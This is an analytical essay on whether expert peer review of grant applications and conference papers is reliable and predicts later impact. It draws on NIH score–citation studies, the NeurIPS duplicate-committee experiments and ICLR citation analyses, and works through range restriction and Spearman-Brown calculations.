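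*How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) has more data on a similarly narrow range of applications. Its 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 NIH applications, which gave about 26 reviews per application. NIH eventually funded all 48 projects, but for half of them the reviewers saw an earlier version that NIH had rejected. The average of three reviewers' scores had a reliability of 0.2, and reaching 0.5 would take twelve reviewers. By the Spearman-Brown formula, both figures imply an ICC of about 0.08 for one reviewer.

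Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, studied 725 biomedical applications, both funded and unfunded. The ICC for a single reviewer was 0.23, close to the Norwegian figures. The narrow range of applications in the NIH experiments therefore explains much of the near-total disagreement there, but agreement is still low when reviewers see the full range.

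### Is it easier to agree about weak work?

If experts are good at rejecting and bad at ranking, they should agree more about weak applications than about strong ones. The study by Gallo and colleagues seems to confirm this. Gallo and colleagues counted an application as fundable if its average score was better than 2.0, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The two reviewers agreed that an application was fundable in only about a third of the roughly 15% that passed, but agreed that it wasn't in 81 to 82% of the rest.

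However, most of this gap comes from where the cut-off is. Few scores are better than 2.0, so two reviewers rarely both give such a score by chance. If two reviewers' scores were unrelated but followed a bell curve with the average and spread that Gallo and colleagues report, they would still agree on about 35% of the applications that pass and 71% of those that fail. The real reviewers agreed about 10 percentage points more often than this on weak applications and no more often on strong ones. This gives the filter view some support, but far less than the raw percentages alone would.

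Judged by the gaps between their scores, however, reviewers agree more about stronger applications. Gallo and colleagues found that reviewers were about one point apart on applications below the cut-off and about 0.6 points apart on those above it. Pina and colleagues also found larger gaps for proposals with lower scores. Reviewers may agree that an application shouldn't get money while disagreeing about whether it is mediocre or terrible. That disagreement matters little to a funder, because the application is rejected either way.

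### What 71% agreement means for GDPval

GDPval's graders choose between deliverables, so their 71% agreement isn't an ICC. We can turn it into a rough accuracy by asking how often a grader picks the consensus winner, the deliverable that most graders would prefer. Let every grader do so with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. Two graders agree when both pick the consensus winner or both pick the other deliverable, so

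*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.71,

which gives *p* ≈ 0.82. About one verdict in five or six would then go against the consensus.

This calculation assumes no ties. Since Patwardhan and colleagues count a tie against a win as half an agreement, the same 71% could come from graders who contradict each other less often but declare more ties. The calculation also assumes that all comparisons are equally hard. At the other extreme, graders could always agree on 42% of comparisons and choose at random on the other 58%, which would also produce 71% agreement (0.42 + 0.58 × 0.5 = 0.71).

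How many graders to hire depends on why they disagree. If each grader independently has a 0.82 chance of picking the consensus winner, a majority of three picks it about 91% of the time. If graders are guessing on the harder comparisons, a majority of three is no better than one grader on those comparisons, because there is no consensus to find and the two deliverables may be equally good.

If grant scores follow a bell curve, two reviewers with an ICC of 0.26 would agree about 58% of the time on which of two random applications is better. GDPval's graders agree much more often, at 71%, but their task may be easier. In 2025, many of the comparisons set a professional's work against that of a clearly weaker model. If the professional wins three-quarters of the time, two graders who choose at random in those proportions would already agree in about 63% of cases. The 71% figure is therefore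 weak evidence of how often experts would agree on two strong deliverables, a comparison that matters more as models improve.

### Shared mistakes and useful disagreement

High agreement among reviewers removes the limit that disagreement puts on how well their ratings can predict a paper's later value, but it doesn't guarantee that the ratings will predict it. Reviewers who all scored papers by counting the references would agree perfectly, with an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 1. Adding more such reviewers and averaging their scores wouldn't help, because averaging cancels only the errors that differ between reviewers.

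In the NIH data, Forscher and colleagues found that reviewers agreed most about the applicant, with a reliability of around 0.3 for three reviewers. They agreed least about the project's significance, for which it would take 17 to 21 reviewers to reach 0.5. The researchers suspect that reviewers were counting past publications and grants, which is easy to do consistently. A funder could raise agreement by telling reviewers to look only at the CV, but it would lose their assessment of the project.

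The same caution applies to an Australian experiment that Bornmann and colleagues recommend as a model. A few highly expert readers each read every proposal in their subdiscipline. With about four readers per proposal, their ratings of the researchers reached a reliability of 0.88, but reviewers agree more easily about the researchers than about any other part of an application.

Disagreement can also mean that reviewers know different things. Bornmann and colleagues cite the statistician John Bailar, who thought very high agreement shows an editor has chosen reviewers who are too alike. Suppose a project's success depends equally on its method and on the importance of its question, and the two are unrelated. If one reviewer judges only the method and another judges only the importance, both perfectly, their scores won't correlate, but their average will predict success perfectly.

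If two reviewers' ratings are uncorrelated, the Spearman-Brown formula gives their average a reliability of zero, and the attenuation formula then implies that it can't predict later value. Both formulas assume that reviewers are interchangeable draws from one pool, so this limit doesn't apply to a team chosen to complement one another, or to an individual reviewer who knows something the others don't.

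Panels rarely give every application one reviewer for method and one for importance, an arrangement in which the reviewers' disagreement would do no harm. If chance decides whether an application gets two method experts or none, its score depends on which reviewers it happens to get. Hesselberg and colleagues compare this to a thermometer whose readings, taken moments apart, differ by 3 °C. Nobody can rely on it, however good the reason for the difference. And when reviewers see the same weaknesses but score them differently, as in the NIH experiment, they aren't contributing different knowledge. To find out how much of the disagreement is informative, researchers have to compare reviewers' scores with what the projects went on to produce.

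## Grant scores and what the funded projects produced

Li and Agha made the largest comparison of this kind. They followed 137,215 R01 grants, NIH's standard grant for a single research project, awarded between 1980 and 2008. Each grant had a percentile score, its rank among the applications the same panel reviewed that year, with lower scores being better. They counted the papers that acknowledged each grant within five years, the citations those papers had received by 2013, and the patents that cited the grant or its papers.

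The comparison deliberately excludes rejected applications. A grant pays for staff and equipment, so funded projects would probably produce more than rejected ones even if panels chose at random. When every project in the comparison has funding, having a grant can't explain why some produced more than others.

### What the controls rule out

Scores averaged 14.2, with a standard deviation of 10.2 points. Without controls, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 18.6% fewer citations. Panels could produce this correlation without judging the science, so Li and Agha added controls one group at a time.

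| Comparing only grants with the same... | Fewer papers | Fewer citations |
|---|---|---|
| (no controls) | 14.6% | 18.6% |
| panel, year and NIH institute | 8.8% | 19.6% |
| and publication record | 7.4% | 15.2% |
| and degrees and experience | 7.5% | 15.4% |
| and earlier NIH grants | 7.4% | 15.2% |
| and institution, gender and ethnicity | 7.3% | 14.8% |

Older grants have had longer to collect citations, and 100 citations may be ordinary in one field and exceptional in another. Comparing only grants that the same panel reviewed in the same year accounts for both differences, and grant scores are still linked to citations.

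The applicant's publication record is the most important control. A panel that only counted past papers would still predict future papers fairly well, because productive people tend to stay productive. Li and Agha therefore controlled for the number of papers from the previous five years, their citations at the time of review, and how many were among the most cited of their year. This shrank the citation gap by about a fifth, so the publication record did not explain most of the scores' predictive power.

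Accounting for applicants' earlier NIH grants, a proxy for skill at writing applications, barely changed the gap. The gap should have narrowed if panels were mainly rewarding that skill. The same goes for prestige and the applicant's institution.

These results support Agha's view that reviewers contribute their own expertise, but they don't prove that the expertise is about the proposed project. Publication counts measure ability only roughly. A reviewer who has heard an applicant speak at conferences may know more about that person than the counts show, and this knowledge could account for some of the remaining 15%.

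Scores one standard deviation worse were also associated with 14% fewer patents, 16% fewer papers in the most-cited 5% of their year, and 22% fewer in the top 0.1%. The relationship was steepest among the best-scored grants. After the controls, grants with scores near 0 (the best) produced about 0.05 more top-0.1% papers each than grants near the 10th percentile. That is one extra paper for every twenty grants, which doubles the average because such papers are so rare.

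Li and Agha found no sign that scores helped predict which funded grants would produce papers that hardly anyone cites, though scores did help predict which would produce highly cited ones. This fits poorly with the view that experts can reject weak work but can't rank good work. But panels had already turned away most of the weak applications before these data begin, so we can learn little from this result about how well they screen out weak work.

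### One percent of the variation

*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalyzed only the 102,740 grants in the same data with scores of 20 or better. By then, NIH seldom funded applications with worse scores. Within this group, scores accounted for about 1% of the variation in productivity.

In a random pair of grants, one from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant has the better score 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

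Fang and colleagues concluded that panels can't tell which good applications will be most productive, and that NIH could save effort by choosing among them by lottery. Li and Agha had concluded from the same grants that peer review adds information, and the arithmetic in both analyses is correct.

### A real slope in a very wide scatter

The median grant in Li and Agha's data received 116 citations. The mean was 291, because a few grants received far more, and the standard deviation was 574. With all the controls, a score one standard deviation worse goes with about 15% fewer citations, or about 43 at the mean. That is less than a tenth of the standard deviation of citations, so the correlation is only about 0.08, and scores explain well under 1% of the variation. Without the controls, the same calculation gives about 0.9%, so the 1% that Fang and colleagues found could already be roughly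 derived from Li and Agha's results.

Citations fall with worse scores at least as steeply among the best-scored grants as among all grants. Within the top 20 percentiles, Fang and colleagues report 9.6 fewer citations for each percentile point worse a grant scored. In the full data, without controls, each point worse is associated with about 2% fewer citations, or roughly 6 fewer at the mean.

The two papers answer different questions. Suppose a funder replaces 1,000 grants scored at 15 with 1,000 otherwise similar grants scored at 5. If Li and Agha's slope holds, the funder can expect about 40,000 more citations. But an official comparing two applications, scored 5 and 15, learns almost nothing from the scores about which will do better. The same is true of an applicant who misses the cut-off by two points.

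Fang and colleagues make a stronger claim that their data support less well. They say grants scored between 3 and 20 are practically indistinguishable in citations, partly because no percentile point in that range differed significantly from its neighbours. But each point has only about 5,000 grants, and their citation counts have a standard deviation of about 600, so the difference between two neighbouring averages is uncertain by about 12 citations. That is more than the 9.6 the slope predicts. Citations could therefore change steadily across the whole range without any two neighbouring points differing significantly.

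*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* repeats the claim that there is essentially no signal between the 2nd and 20th percentiles. It cites the 54% figure, which covers all scores from 0 to 20 and so can't show that the signal stops at the 2nd percentile. The signal is weak across that whole range, which is enough to support the practical argument about funding lines.

Fang and colleagues also suggest that timing might partly explain the correlation, because citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, while tighter budgets meant that newer grants needed better scores. This is a reasonable concern about their own figures, which they couldn't adjust for year. Li and Agha did adjust for year and still found a link between scores and citations.

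A small study can easily miss a link this weak. A researcher needs about 1,200 grants to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.08. One of the earlier studies that Fang and colleagues cite found no link between scores and publications, but it had only a little over 400 grants, and a study of that size would miss such a correlation about two times in three. Another study, of 1,492 grants from the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, also found no link, and sample size is less likely to explain that result. Gallo and Glisson (2018), in *External Tests of Peer Review Validity Via Impact Measures*, point out that studies of that institute's grants had divided citations by the money spent, and that a later analysis without this step found a moderate correlation.

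### A correlation that depends on grouping

Outside NIH, the results look stronger at first. *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures* (Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues, 2014) examined a biomedical funding programme whose name was confidential. The programme received 2,063 applications between 1999 and 2006 and funded 227. Panels of about ten reviewers scored each application from 1 (best) to 5, and the researchers later counted citations to the funded projects' papers, adjusting for each paper's age. They report that scores explained 44% of the variation in citations.

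That 44% is for averages. The researchers sorted the grants into 21 groups, one for each score, and compared each group's average citations with its score. Averaging removes most of the scatter between individual grants that makes prediction hard. In a simpler test, they compared individual grants in the better-scored half with those in the worse-scored half. The difference in citations was significant, but by a standard conversion of the test result, the split explains only about 3% of the variation.

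Even 3% is several times the NIH figure. The programme chose new panels each year to fit that year's applications, and reviewed every application as new. At NIH, applicants could revise and resubmit, and the researchers suspect that a revised application's score partly reflects how well the applicant answered the reviewers. But with 227 grants, chance could also account for much of the difference.

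Citation impact was concentrated here too, with 30% of the grants producing 89% of it. A third of the grants produced no publications. Gallo and Glisson found that the median score of those grants was 1.9, slightly worse than the median of 1.7 for the productive ones.

### Do disputed applications do better?

*Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* (Barnett, Glisson and Gallo, 2018) found that disagreement among reviewers did not predict citations for the same 227 grants, whether measured by the spread of the scores or by the gap between the highest and lowest. The paper tested the idea that a funder might do better to look for applications that divide reviewers when outcomes are this lopsided. A proposal that one expert loves and another hates could be a risky idea that would be very valuable if it worked, and an average score would hide that. The mean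 score did predict citations, and the best-scored grants collected about twice the average.

However, these grants include hardly any of the cases that matter most, proposals with one admirer and several doubters. Such proposals rarely got funded, so they left no citations to count. Among the funded projects, disagreement correlated strongly with how bad the worst score was (0.80) and hardly at all with how good the best one was (0.05). When reviewers disagreed, usually one of them disliked a project that the rest admired.

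### What happens when only the winners have outcomes

The same gap weakens every study described so far. The programme funded 11% of its applications, and NIH's R01 grants come overwhelmingly from the better-scored part of the pile. This is range restriction, and its effect on a correlation follows from a standard formula:

*r*′ = *r* × *u* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*² × *u*²)

Here *r* is the correlation between scores and outcomes among all applicants, *r*′ is the same correlation among funded applicants, and *u* is the standard deviation of scores among funded applicants divided by the standard deviation among all applicants.

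Suppose scores and outcomes correlate at 0.4 among all applicants, both follow a bell curve, and the funder takes the top fifth. Scores in the top fifth of a bell curve have about 0.47 times the spread of the whole, so

*r*′ = 0.4 × 0.47 / √(1 − 0.16 + 0.16 × 0.22) ≈ 0.20.

The share of variation that scores explain falls from 16% to 4%. The correlation is about 0.25 if the funder takes the top half and about 0.18 if it takes the top tenth.

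Fang and colleagues found that scores explained 1% of the variance among the top-scored grants, which is a correlation of about 0.09. If those grants were the top fifth of a bell curve, running the formula backwards gives a correlation of about 0.19 among all applicants, and the better-scored of two random applications would turn out better about 56% of the time. Range restriction therefore accounts for part of the weakness, but on these assumptions it doesn't hide a strong predictor. Nobody has seen what the rejected projects would have produced, though, and the trend could be steeper or flatter among them.

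*Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) illustrates the problem with a test that the psychologist Robert Thorndike designed to select trainee pilots. Test scores correlated with success in training at 0.64 overall, but at only 0.18 among the 13% of candidates with the best scores. The formula predicts about 0.34 for that group, so something else probably weakened the correlation as well. One likely cause is that training was graded pass or fail, so results vary little when most of the top candidates pass.

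### Exceptions, cuts and revisions

Lindner and Nakamura, who worked at the NIH centre that runs most of the agency's grant reviews, argue that studies of funded grants can't test those reviews. NIH funded 17.4% of the 39,337 applications they examined from 2007 and 2008, and 97% of the funded ones had scores of 30 or better. Besides this narrow range of scores, they object that citation counts alone are not a valid measure of scientific impact. They have two further objections, about how NIH chooses and changes the projects it funds.

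About 15% of awards went to applications that would have lost if NIH had followed the scores strictly, and the share ranged from 3% to 42% across institutes. Officials picked these applications by hand after reading the reviews, so the funded ones are likely to be better than most applications with similar scores. This would make scores look less predictive than they are. Li and Agha's data show slight signs of this effect. Among the roughly 1% of grants with scores worse than 50, those with worse scores produced more citations.

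The project NIH funds also often differs from the one the panel read. Officials negotiate with applicants, who may fix a weak design or drop a pointless experiment, but the score stays the same. Budgets and durations also shrink, and Lindner and Nakamura found larger cuts for projects with worse scores.

Hand-picking and repairs help the weaker-scored projects, which hides some of the reviewers' skill. Cuts hurt those projects and so make reviewers look more skilful than they were, a point Fang and colleagues make against Li and Agha. No one has measured the sizes of these effects, so it isn't clear whether the published correlations are too low or too high overall.

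Barnett, Glisson and Gallo answer that better scores should still go with better results on average among funded grants, even if the range of scores is narrow. They add that exceptions widen that range, which makes a link easier to detect. They also argue that if reviewers thought a project would survive a smaller budget, its results still test their judgment. The NIH data do show a link between scores and results, though a small one. Range restriction can explain why a correlation is small, but a funder can't cite it as evidence that the correlation would otherwise be large.

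Lindner and Nakamura say that a proper test would fund applications at random across the whole range of scores. No funder has done this, because it would mean paying for projects that reviewers consider hopeless. A few events have come closer to such a test than the usual follow-up of funded projects does.

### Money for projects below the line

In 2009, the US government's economic stimulus gave NIH an extra $10.4 billion. NIH spent some of it on about 4,500 projects that reviewers had judged worthwhile but that had missed the funding cut-off. Park, Lee and Kim (2014), in *Project Selection in NIH*, compared these with projects that NIH had funded from its regular budget.

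Papers from the stimulus projects had 13.8% less citation impact per dollar spent than papers from the regular projects. The regular projects were 2.2 percentage points more likely to produce a paper in the most-cited 5%. The two groups were about equally likely to produce nothing, which fits Li and Agha's finding that scores predict highly cited papers better than they predict failures.

But when Park and colleagues compared projects with similar teams, recent funding and institutions, the difference almost vanished. This conflicts with Li and Agha, who found that most of the link remained after they controlled for track record and institution. Park and colleagues' stimulus study covered far fewer grants, and it controlled for team size, which may itself depend on how ambitious the project is. Still, panels may choose well near the cut-off mainly because they choose well-equipped teams.

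Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, describes a smaller study of the heart, lung and blood institute. It compared 165 grants below the cut-off with 458 above it and found no clear difference in citation impact per dollar. With so few grants, the study could easily have missed a gap of 14%.

### Following the people who lost

Researchers can also follow rejected applicants, who usually go on working and publishing. Gallo and Glisson reviewed 48 studies of whether funding decisions match scientific impact. Some predictive validity appeared in 91% of the studies that included unfunded applicants or projects, compared with 71% of those that didn't. The difference may arise because including unfunded work widens the range of quality, or because grants help winners publish more. Many of the effects were small, and several studies suggested that reviewers could separate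 poor proposals from better ones but couldn't rank the best.

Some findings about rejected applicants make reviewers look worse than they are. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) describes a comparison in which the best rejected applicants had higher citation impact than an equal number of winners. If "best" means the most cited, this would happen even with good reviewers. For example, if scores correlate with citation impact at 0.5 and the funder takes the top fifth, the winners average about 0.7 standard deviations above the mean of all applicants, while an equal number of the most-cited rejected applicants average about 1.0. The rejected applicants have the higher average because they were picked with hindsight from a group four times as large.

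Rejected applicants who apply again are a selected group too. In a study of more than 100,000 applications to six funders, the Research on Research Institute (RoRI) compared people who had narrowly missed early-career funding with people who had narrowly won it. Among those who applied again, the people who had missed out the first time had higher citation impact. RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the 'Matthew effect' in science* attributes this mainly to unsuccessful applicants being more likely to try again if their research has gone well. A funder that looked only at returning applicants would wrongly conclude that its reviewers had picked the weaker candidates.

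### A lone supporter among rejected papers

Wang avoids some of these problems by using conference papers, which can still be cited after they are rejected. The AI conference ICLR publishes reviewers' scores for rejected papers as well as accepted ones, and Wang studied 10,625 rejections from 2017 to 2024. The question came from funding policy. Some funders have tried or proposed a "golden ticket", which lets one reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would turn down. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has used one since 2017.

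Wang compared ways the conference could have chosen extra papers to accept each year, equal to 10% of those it had already accepted. Papers with the highest mean scores later ranked 6.6 percentile points higher for citations than a random draw from the rejected papers. Papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer, after adjusting for the mean, did about as well as the random draw, so a lone supporter didn't detectably improve prediction beyond the mean score. The 227 grants had included no such cases.

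The gain from the mean score implies a correlation of about 0.13 among rejected papers. Scores therefore carried some information well below the acceptance line, a range Lindner and Nakamura had complained that no one could examine. But these reviewers were reading finished papers, which are easier to judge than plans. Wang also could not trace citation records for about 30% of the rejected papers. And the analysis covers average citations, whereas supporters of golden tickets hope for a rare breakthrough, which could make up for many failures.

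### Lotteries as experiments

When funders choose among good applications by lottery, they also create a randomised trial. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) compared winners and losers of a lottery run by New Zealand's Health Research Council, following 88 shortlisted researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 5% fewer papers than losers and received 6% more citations.

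The trial measures the effect of the money, not the accuracy of the scores, but the effect matters for testing the scores. If a grant hardly changes what a researcher produces, a study can compare winners with losers without crediting the panel for what the money did. The trial is too small to show whether the effect is that weak, because its 95% interval for publications runs from a third fewer to 39% more. It also counts everything a researcher published, so it could miss an effect on the proposed project if losers wrote just as many papers about something else.

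A lottery could also test the scores if reviewers scored every application in the pool and the funder kept the scores out of the draw. The winners would then be a random sample of the pool, and a researcher could check whether those with better scores produced more. The sample would still include only applications that passed the quality check. Because the correlations have been so weak, the test would need at least hundreds of grants, and it would take several years. The British Academy began its lottery in 2022 and has extended it to 2028, partly because the first three years were too short to show what grants of up to two years had produced, according to its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025).

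## Scores for finished papers and their later influence

Wang and others have followed papers that reviewers rejected. The best-known study of this kind began at NeurIPS in 2014, when Cortes and Lawrence had two separate committees judge the same papers.

### Two verdicts on 166 papers

Cortes and Lawrence randomly chose 170 of the 1,678 submissions and randomly divided the reviewers into two committees. They split the area chairs, the senior researchers who steer each decision, by hand so that both committees had enough expertise. Each of the 170 papers received at least three reviews from each committee, and its authors wrote a separate rebuttal to each committee. The conference accepted a paper if either committee wanted it.

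Before seeing the results, Cortes guessed that the committees would disagree on 25% of the papers, and Lawrence guessed 20%. Four papers dropped out, and the committees disagreed on 43 of the other 166, or 25.9% (this appears as 25.0% in the study's main text, a misprint). Both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101.

The result was in line with the forecasts, but it alarmed many researchers because it implied that a different committee would have replaced about half the accepted papers. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, with only 22 in common. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would have disagreed on 37.5% of them and shared a quarter of their choices. The real committees agreed more often than that, though the numbers are small. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a second committee would also accept between 38% and 64% of the papers accepted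 by the first.

### How much of a score is personal

To find the source of the disagreement, Cortes and Lawrence modelled each score as a sum of three parts:

score = shared quality + reviewer offset + personal opinion

A reviewer's score can be split into three parts. Shared quality is what all reviewers of a paper see in it, and the offset is the reviewer's general strictness or leniency. Personal opinion is whatever remains, so it could be taste, error or knowledge that the other reviewers lack. Fitting this model to about 6,000 scores gave variances of 1.28 for shared quality, 0.24 for the offset and 1.27 for personal opinion. Once the conference had calibrated the scores by removing the offsets, about half of the remaining variation was personal (1.27 / (1.28 + 1.27)).

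The share of a score that is personal to the reviewer may well be larger than half. If half of each score is shared, two individual reviewers should correlate at 0.50, and the averages of two groups of three should correlate at 0.75. The committees' average scores correlated at 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence treat this as a good match for the 0.50 expected of individual reviewers, but averages should be compared with 0.75. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a correlation of 0.55 between averages of three reviewers implies about 0.29 between individuals, which is close to the figures for grants and journals. About 70% of a calibrated score would then be personal.

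One possible reason for the gap is that reviewers on the same committee discussed each paper, which may have raised agreement within committees but not between them, as in the NIH panels.

The acceptance decisions also fit the lower correlation, 0.55. If the two committees' scores follow bell curves and correlate at that level, the second committee would accept 51% of the first committee's papers, which is almost exactly what happened. When Cortes and Lawrence simulated a conference with three reviewers per paper and scores that were half shared between reviewers, the second committee accepted about 63%.

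### Seven years of citations

In 2021, Cortes and Lawrence looked up the citations of all 414 papers the conference had accepted. They also searched for the 1,264 rejected papers and found 680, of which 427 had appeared at other conferences or in journals. The other 253 were available only as preprints or PDFs online. Cortes and Lawrence used the logarithm of each citation count so that a few highly cited papers wouldn't dominate the results.

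| What reviewers rated | Papers | Correlation with citations (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, from 1 to 10 | 414 accepted | 0.05 ± 0.05 |
| Likely impact, high or low | 414 accepted | 0.16 ± 0.05 |
| Confidence in their own review, from 1 to 5 | 414 accepted | 0.25 ± 0.05 |
| Quality, from 1 to 10 | 680 rejected | 0.22 ± 0.04 |

A correlation of 0.22 means that the higher-scored of two rejected papers had more citations about 57% of the time, compared with 52% for accepted papers. The most-cited rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

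Reviewers rated likely impact by judging whether a paper was different enough to have a major effect on part of the field. These ratings predicted citations somewhat better than their quality scores did, even though the two committees agreed less about impact (a correlation of 0.27) than about quality. Reviewers therefore had some information about which accepted papers would be influential, but the quality score did not capture it.

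It is odd that confidence did best, because reviewers use that scale only to rate how sure they are and how well they know the literature. The two committees' confidence scores correlated at 0.39, so they partly reflect something about the paper. That could be clarity, as Cortes and Lawrence suspect, or the topic. A paper in a crowded area is more likely to get reviewers who know the area well, and has more potential citers. The data can't separate these explanations, and clarity may be a merit in its own right.

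### Does the narrow range explain the missing correlation?

Cortes and Lawrence's conclusion that reviewers can identify poor papers but not good ones is based on the difference between a correlation of 0.22 for rejected papers and 0.05 for accepted papers. Range restriction would produce some difference anyway, because the accepted papers were roughly the top quarter by score and the rejected papers' scores covered a much wider range.

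Suppose scores follow a bell curve, the conference accepts the top quarter, and scores predict citations equally well along the whole scale. A correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers then implies about 0.29 among all submissions and about 0.15 among accepted ones. The observed correlation among accepted papers, 0.05, is lower, but the difference is only about 1.8 standard errors, so it could plausibly be due to chance.

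The narrower range therefore explains a little under half of the gap between 0.22 and 0.05, and the rest may be a real difference or noise. The calculation also assumes that the 680 traced papers are typical of all the rejected ones. If the missing papers mostly had low scores, the traced group covers a narrower range than assumed. The expected correlation among accepted papers would then be somewhat higher than 0.15, which would strengthen Cortes and Lawrence's case.

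Reviewers' scores weakly predict citations across all submissions in these data, but the data don't establish that the scores stop predicting citations among papers good enough to accept.

### The 2021 repeat

As program chairs of NeurIPS in 2021, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment, which they describe in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). The conference received 9,122 submissions that year, more than five times as many as in 2014. This time the committees did not know which papers had a second set of reviewers.

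| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| The same, if committees chose at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

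The two experiments gave nearly the same result, so the first was not a fluke, and the conference's growth did not make its decisions noticeably more random. The 23.0% figure slightly understates disagreement, because it counts as agreement 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6%. Some disagreements were marginal, however. If a rejection counts as matching an acceptance whenever the area chair had marked the decision as close, the share of disagreements falls from 23.0% to 16.0%.

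The committees agreed least about which papers were the best. One chose 29 of the papers for a talk or a "spotlight" and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues warn that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions.

Much of this disagreement comes from the high cut-off, as it did with fundable grant applications, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that experts can't rank good work. If two committees' scores were bell-shaped and correlated at 0.59, and each committee chose the top 3% of 882 papers, they would share about seven. The actual committees shared three, but with such small numbers the difference could be chance. Area chairs also chose the highlighted papers partly for their appeal to a broad audience, not for high scores alone.

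In a survey at the same conference, co-authors who ranked their joint papers by scientific contribution also disagreed with each other roughly a third of the time. They knew the work far better than any reviewer, so reviewers would probably still disagree sometimes even if they read the papers more closely.

### Scores and citations at ICLR

ICLR publishes its review scores, so outsiders can do the same follow-up there. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2020) ranked papers by citations per day online and compared that ranking with the ranking by average score. Across all submissions to ICLR 2020, the correlation was 0.46, far higher than any of the NeurIPS correlations.

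Tran and colleagues think most of this correlation comes from acceptance, because people see accepted papers at the conference and cite them. Calculated separately for each group, the correlation was 0.22 for rejected and withdrawn papers, 0.17 for posters, and about zero for spotlights and talks. But there were only 107 spotlights and 48 talks, so the study could easily have missed a correlation of 0.15 in those groups.

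Range restriction lowers these correlations too. If ICLR had accepted papers strictly by score, and acceptance had no effect on citations, an overall correlation of 0.46 would fall to about 0.35 among rejected papers. The observed correlation is lower, at 0.22, which is consistent with acceptance itself increasing citations. As at NeurIPS, the 0.22 among rejected papers suggests a correlation of about 0.29 across all submissions once the effect of acceptance is removed. With a correlation of 0.29, the higher-scored of two random papers would have more citations about 59% of the time.

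The posters are harder to reconcile with Cortes and Lawrence's conclusion. Their scores covered a much narrower range than the rejected papers' scores, yet the correlation was nearly as high. So there is no sign that ICLR reviewers judged acceptable papers less well than weak ones. But ICLR's scores are public, so researchers may have read the highest-scored posters first. The follow-up was also short, because Tran and colleagues published their study in the same year as the conference.

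Acceptance may predict citations partly because both depend on fame. Tran and colleagues found no meaningful link between a university's rank and the scores its papers received. But when two papers had the same average score, area chairs were more likely to accept the one from a top-ten university, an advantage equivalent to about 0.15 points in average score. Authors at famous universities may also attract more readers. If so, area chairs who favour them will seem better at predicting citations.

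The highest correlation reported for rejected papers is probably wrong. Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*, compared human reviewers with a language model trained to predict citations. They report a correlation of 0.492 between human ratings and citations for the 1,000 most-cited papers that had been rejected and then published elsewhere, against 0.18 for the 1,000 most-cited accepted papers. If correct, these figures would strongly support Cortes and Lawrence.

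However, their own table shows that the most-cited tenth of the rejected papers averaged a rating of 5.32 out of 10, and the least-cited tenth averaged 5.06. With a correlation near 0.49, the two groups' average ratings should differ by about 1.7 standard deviations. For that to equal the 0.26-point gap, the ratings would need a standard deviation of about 0.15 points, which is implausibly small for averages of a few whole-number scores.

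### Papers that redirect research

A paper can be cited often without changing what other researchers work on. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Huang, 2026) used 36,113 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025 to test whether reviewers recognise papers that change the direction of later research.

Huang started from the network of citations among these papers and had a computer follow random paths through it. An algorithm then used the paths to give each paper two lists of numbers, or vectors. The past vector (*p*) represents the work the paper builds on, and the future vector (*f*) represents the work that builds on the paper. The measure is

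Δ = 1 − cos(*f*, *p*),

where the cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. Δ is small when later research stays close to what came before the paper, and large when later research has moved elsewhere.

Review scores had almost no correlation with Δ (−0.003). Accepted and rejected papers had almost the same average, 0.760 and 0.762. Rejected papers were slightly more likely to be in the top tenth.

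This result is evidence about reviewers only to the extent that Δ measures what it is meant to, and there are reasons to doubt that it does. Huang could calculate Δ for only 22,302 papers (62%), and only from citations between ICLR submissions. A method that changed medical imaging but that few ICLR submissions cited would not stand out.

The measure also ranks some well-known papers surprisingly low. A 2021 award winner that helped establish the diffusion models behind many image generators is at the 26th percentile, and a 2022 winner on the same kind of model is at the 8th. Huang explains that later work stayed close to the research these papers extended, so their past and future vectors are similar. A paper that makes an existing approach succeed can therefore score low.

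The rankings are also unstable. Huang repeated the analysis with fewer random paths per paper, generated in parallel instead of one after another. The new rankings correlated slightly negatively with the original ones, at about −0.15 on average. Rankings from the same procedure with different random starting points correlated at about 0.55. An outcome this unreliable can't correlate much with review scores, however good the reviewers are.

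Δ contains some signal, because in the main analysis a paper from the most-cited 2% had a higher Δ than a random other paper 83% of the time. But that check used the same citation network as Δ. Huang argues that averages over large groups are more trustworthy than the ranks of individual papers. This may be true, but the lack of a link between Δ and scores is still weak evidence that reviewers can't recognise important work.

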